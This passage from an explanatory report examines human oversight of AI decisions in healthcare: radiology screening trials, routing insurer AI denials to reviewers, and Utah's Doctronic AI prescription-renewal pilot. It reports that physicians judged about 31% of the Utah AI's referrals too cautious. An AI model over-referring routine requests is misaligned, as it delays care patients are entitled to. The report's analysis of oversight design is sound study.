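| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

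The trial established that the new method is not much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the confidence interval, which runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, rules out an increase that large. This is a very good result for a method that needs little more than half the reading time. The 12% fall in interval cancers that news reports emphasized could easily be due to chance.

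The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and some of those may have been slow-growing ones that would never have hurt the patient. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. If they had found only 262 with AI, the 82 interval cancers would have given a sensitivity of about 76%.

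The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the images. A single radiologist might have missed more cancers if the software had chosen who read each mammogram without marking the images.

### Why coverage decisions are harder to redesign

An insurer could copy the routing rule by having one doctor read most recommended denials and two read those where a mistake is most likely or most harmful. But MASAI had several advantages that an insurer lacks.

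Two specialists originally read every screening image, so the researchers could remove one and still leave a full human reading. An insurer whose only doctor spends seconds on a file has no second reading to remove.

Errors in screening are also easier to discover than errors in insurance decisions. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, and the researchers followed the women for two years. When an insurer refuses rehabilitation and the patient recovers slowly at home, nobody learns how the patient would have done with it. This is also why the MASAI software estimated the risk of cancer, while an insurer's model may estimate only what its reviewers would have decided.

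The financial incentives also differ. Recalling a woman for more tests costs the Swedish health system a little and may save her life, but when an insurer's reviewer approves a nursing home stay, the insurer pays thousands of dollars. If the insurer sets the routing rule to limit its own losses, it will have the second doctor look for mistaken approvals.

An insurer could still run a comparable trial by randomly assigning recommended denials to its usual process or to a risk-based one. Independent doctors would then read a sample from each group, without knowing which process had been used, and count the wrong denials. Their findings would replace the two-year follow-up.

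### Assigning cases under a workload limit

MASAI used a fixed rule, but software can also choose who reads each case from the hours available. Computer scientists study this problem as "learning to defer" under workload constraints. For each case i and reviewer j, let x_ij be 1 if that reviewer gets the case and 0 otherwise. Reviewer 0 stands for nobody, which means that the machine's decision takes effect. If c_ij is the expected harm from giving case i to reviewer j, the aim is to

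minimize Σ_i Σ_j c_ij x_ij

with exactly one choice for each case, Σ_j x_ij = 1, and no human reviewer working more than the available time, Σ_i t_ij x_ij ≤ T_j. Here t_ij is the time reviewer j needs for case i, and T_j is that reviewer's total time.

A simple approximate solution for a single team is to review cases in order of the expected harm prevented per minute of review, starting with the highest. To calculate this figure, the team multiplies the chance that the machine is wrong by the harm of the error and by the chance that a reviewer would catch it, then divides by the minutes the review takes.

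Suppose software recommends refusing to pay for 300 blood tests and refusing to approve 40 infusions. Of these recommendations, 10% are wrong for the tests and 5% for the infusions, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they review. Wrongly refusing an infusion does 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing to pay for a test. Reviewing a test takes four minutes and reviewing an infusion takes 20, and the team has 20 hours in total.

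| How the team spends 20 hours | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| All 300 tests, where the software is most often wrong | 24 |
| All 40 infusions, then 100 tests | 168 |
| All 40 infusions, then a second doctor for 20 of them | 176 |

Reviewing the cases where the software is most often wrong is the worst plan. Even a second review of an infusion prevents more harm per minute than a first review of a test, assuming the second doctor's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both doctors read the same misleading summary, the second will probably miss what the first missed.

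The example also leaves hundreds of tests unreviewed. Where the law requires a clinician to review every denial, assigning a test to reviewer 0 can only mean approving it, and the insurer has to pay. It would be fair to include that cost in the calculation, but doing so shows the method's main danger, which is that the formula works with any definition of harm the insurer enters. If "harm" means money spent on care, the same formula will assign reviewers to find more requests to refuse.

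The estimates are also hard to get. An insurer has to audit decisions to learn how often its software is wrong, and test the doctors to learn how often each one catches errors. Both rates can change when the software changes.

### Asking for the reviewer's opinion first

Sending the right case to a doctor helps little if the doctor simply agrees with the machine. One remedy is to hide the machine's recommendation until the doctor has recorded a decision. Mello and colleagues would go further by having insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommended denial, even if this saves less time. They cite no trial of the idea.

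In the CORA experiment with skin disease questions, physicians recorded their own answers before seeing CORA's. When CORA was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers, so recording an opinion first doesn't prevent people from deferring afterwards. It may still reduce deference, but the experiment can't show by how much because it had no group that saw CORA's answer from the start.

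A stronger design would not let the first doctor change the answer. If the doctor and the software disagreed, a second doctor would decide without knowing which answer was the software's. Disagreement in 15% of cases would add about 15% to the number of human readings. This design would not catch mistakes that the first doctor and the software both made.

Removing the machine's help altogether costs more. UnitedHealthcare's tool for finding evidence in records saved six to ten minutes per review. Adding that much time to each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 would require about 210 to 360 more full-time staff. The industry could afford that, but an insurer might instead hide the machine's output in a random 5% of cases. If reviewers denied 60% of requests when they saw the recommendation and 45% of similar ones when they didn't, the insurer would know the recommendation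 was influencing them. It would then have to find out which set of decisions was correct.

### Test cases and forced pauses

Planting faulty files to measure reviewers' catch rate might also raise that rate, because it makes errors more common. In the earlier example of drafted messages, only 1% of drafts were faulty, so an odd detail was too weak a sign to investigate. If planted drafts raised that share to 5%, an odd detail would mean about a 30% chance of a fault, and the reviewer would investigate.

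The planted drafts would add about 4% to the reading. The investigations would add more, since reviewers would now look into roughly one draft in seven, and most of those would be sound. Naito also suggests regular audits with seeded errors, but their purpose is to detect when overloaded reviewers begin to miss more errors. Testing whether seeding makes insurance reviewers more careful would require a separate trial. The insurer would also have to ensure that no planted denial reached a real patient.

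Software can force a pause by keeping the "deny" button inactive for a while. A 30-second delay on every Medicare Advantage denial would take the time of only about 18 full-time reviewers, but a doctor could easily wait it out without reviewing anything. Requiring the doctor to mark the passage in the record that supports the denial would at least make them open the record, but it directs their attention to the evidence against the patient. A better form would also require the strongest evidence in favor of the request, and would not let the software fill in either answer.

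Hospital experience suggests using stronger barriers cautiously, because the warfarin alert delayed treatment for some patients who needed the antibiotic. A barrier to denying care is safer for the patient, because if it stops a correct denial, the insurer bears the cost.

Showing reviewers ratings of the advice's likely accuracy is a gentler method with better evidence. In the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, physicians did better when they saw these ratings alongside the advice. An insurer could show its doctors similar ratings, provided someone had checked the ratings against audited cases.

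### Defaults, incentives and minimum times

The deadlines that took effect in January 2026 speed up insurers' decisions without improving them. AcademyHealth points out that a plan can comply by issuing the same denial in 72 hours instead of two weeks, and it expects the deadlines to lead to more denials.

A rule requiring insurers to approve any request they have not properly reviewed by the deadline would shift the cost of understaffing to them. The insurer with ten reviewers and work for 63 would have to pay the 252,000 claims it had no time to review properly, and would probably hire more reviewers or flag fewer claims. Insurers would reasonably object that a sudden rise in requests or a computer failure could force them to approve expensive and unnecessary care, but the rule could allow extensions for such events. A more serious difficulty is that reviewers might rush to deny requests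 just before the deadline, so the rule would need to define a proper review.

A minimum review time is one possible definition. A four-minute minimum would have given a doctor time to look at each denied nerve test and, at the $10 per four minutes assumed earlier, still left Cigna about $125 better off per denial. The studies of radiologists and patent examiners suggest that more time can improve decisions, although they don't test a legal minimum. A uniform minimum wastes time on simple files and may be too short for difficult ones. A daily limit on cases per reviewer would let doctors give difficult files more time, and a regulator could check it from staffing records.

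Agreeing with the machine should also take as much effort as overriding it. If an override needs a written reason, so should a denial that follows the recommendation. Writing a short reason might take 20 seconds, much less than a proper review. Reviewers may paste the same sentence into every file, but an insurer could discourage this by having a colleague read a few reasons alongside the records each month.

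Targets tied to the algorithm, such as naviHealth's 1% limit, are harder to defend. An employer that removes them still needs a way to notice careless staff. It could check a sample of each person's files for accuracy, and count unjustified denials as heavily as unjustified extensions. That takes more work than comparing the length of a stay with the algorithm's prediction. Accounts from naviHealth suggest that targets discourage staff from disagreeing with the algorithm, but the effect of removing one is unknown. An insurer could measure it by dropping the target for some randomly chosen teams first and auditing every team's decisions.

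These changes don't alter the insurer's incentive to deny claims, since it keeps the savings while patients and doctors bear most of the burden. Fines for wrong denials could help, but only if they account for how many go undetected. If a wrong denial saves $1,000 and auditors examine 2% of all denials, the fine for each one they find would have to exceed $50,000 to make wrong denials unprofitable. A fairer method would apply the sample's error rate to all denials. If 13 of 100 sampled denials were wrong, an insurer with 10,000 denials would pay fines for an estimated 1,300. Insurers would dispute the auditors' judgments, and with so much money at stake, several doctors would need to review each file.

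### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Most of these remedies still require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. Utah is testing whether later checks can replace prior approval. In January 2026, the state agreed to let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

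Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah has three phases. A physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and reviews then become monthly, according to a contract summary from Healthesystems. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases.

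That difference affects what the state can learn about the rate of dangerous errors. If physicians find none in 250 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 reviewed cases without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%. If the company checked only 100 of the next 1,000 cases and found none, the upper limit would be about 0.86%, or about 860 dangerous renewals in every 100,000.

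In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Out of every 100 requests, physicians agreed with about 65 recommended renewals, questioned six or seven, and considered about nine referrals too cautious.

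The state also reported a higher agreement rate: in 97% of recommended renewals, either the first physician or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so this step could raise the rate but not lower it. A fair comparison would also send the second physician some of the renewals the first had accepted.

Agreement is weak evidence of safety in any case, because the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no reason to object. On the other hand, erring on the side of caution was right for a new system, and most of the doubtful renewals apparently needed only more information. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*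 said nobody had reported a serious safety incident and none of the disagreements analyzed involved more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also said the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the agreement only after it was made, asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The board argued that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient and look for side effects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason won't apply in the later phases, when nobody will review renewals beforehand. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

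Critics have also questioned who would be responsible for a mistake. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. It adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checkups, and that automatic renewal could end this practice. Having a physician check the renewal on a screen wouldn't restore those visits.

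The state has responded to some of this. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah presentation, officials reported that an independent evaluation had begun and that they had removed one drug from the list and changed the terms to clarify liability. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had not yet tested later review. Even so, by October Utah had four such pilots and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. One of the other pilots, from the psychiatric clinic Legion Health, has the same three phases but counts requests instead of patients.

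### Which errors can wait for a later check

A later check protects a patient only if it happens before the harm. If the AI renews a blood pressure drug for someone who should have had a blood test first, a physician who notices within a week can usually arrange the test. If it renews a drug that reacts dangerously with one the patient started yesterday, a monthly review may come too late. Utah could keep review before renewal for drugs where an error can cause serious harm within days, and review the rest after renewal.

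Sampling protects individual patients even less. A physician who checks 10% of renewals will miss nine out of ten mistakes. Sampling mostly helps later patients, if the company uses the errors it finds to correct the system. To help earlier patients affected by the same errors, someone would also have to find and contact them.

Waiting for a doctor can also cause harm. A patient who runs out of an antidepressant while the request waits in a queue may be worse off than one whose renewal nobody checked. Prior review is therefore safest only when a reviewer is available soon enough. The pilot should provide some evidence on this, because the state plans to measure benefits in the later phases.

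In insurance, an approval is the easiest decision to check afterwards, because a wrongly approved claim costs the insurer money but rarely hurts the patient. The money can be hard to recover, though. Traditional Medicare, which usually pays claims before reviewing them, received $10.6 billion in fraudulent catheter claims from a single scheme. Investigators caught it by analyzing billing data, a form of later review that looks for suspicious patterns instead of reading every file.

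Refusing to pay for completed care is also reversible, as long as the insurer looks for its own mistakes rather than relying on appeals, which few patients make. An insurer that found an error in a sampled claim could search for every other claim affected by the same error and pay them all.

When an insurer denies care that a patient is still waiting for, paying later cannot undo the delay. Even patients who won their appeals over nursing home care waited five or six extra days on average. If a state applied Utah's phases to insurance, it could let software with a good record approve requests without prior review. The same record would not justify letting the software deny requests without prior review, because a later reviewer might correct the error too late to help the patient.
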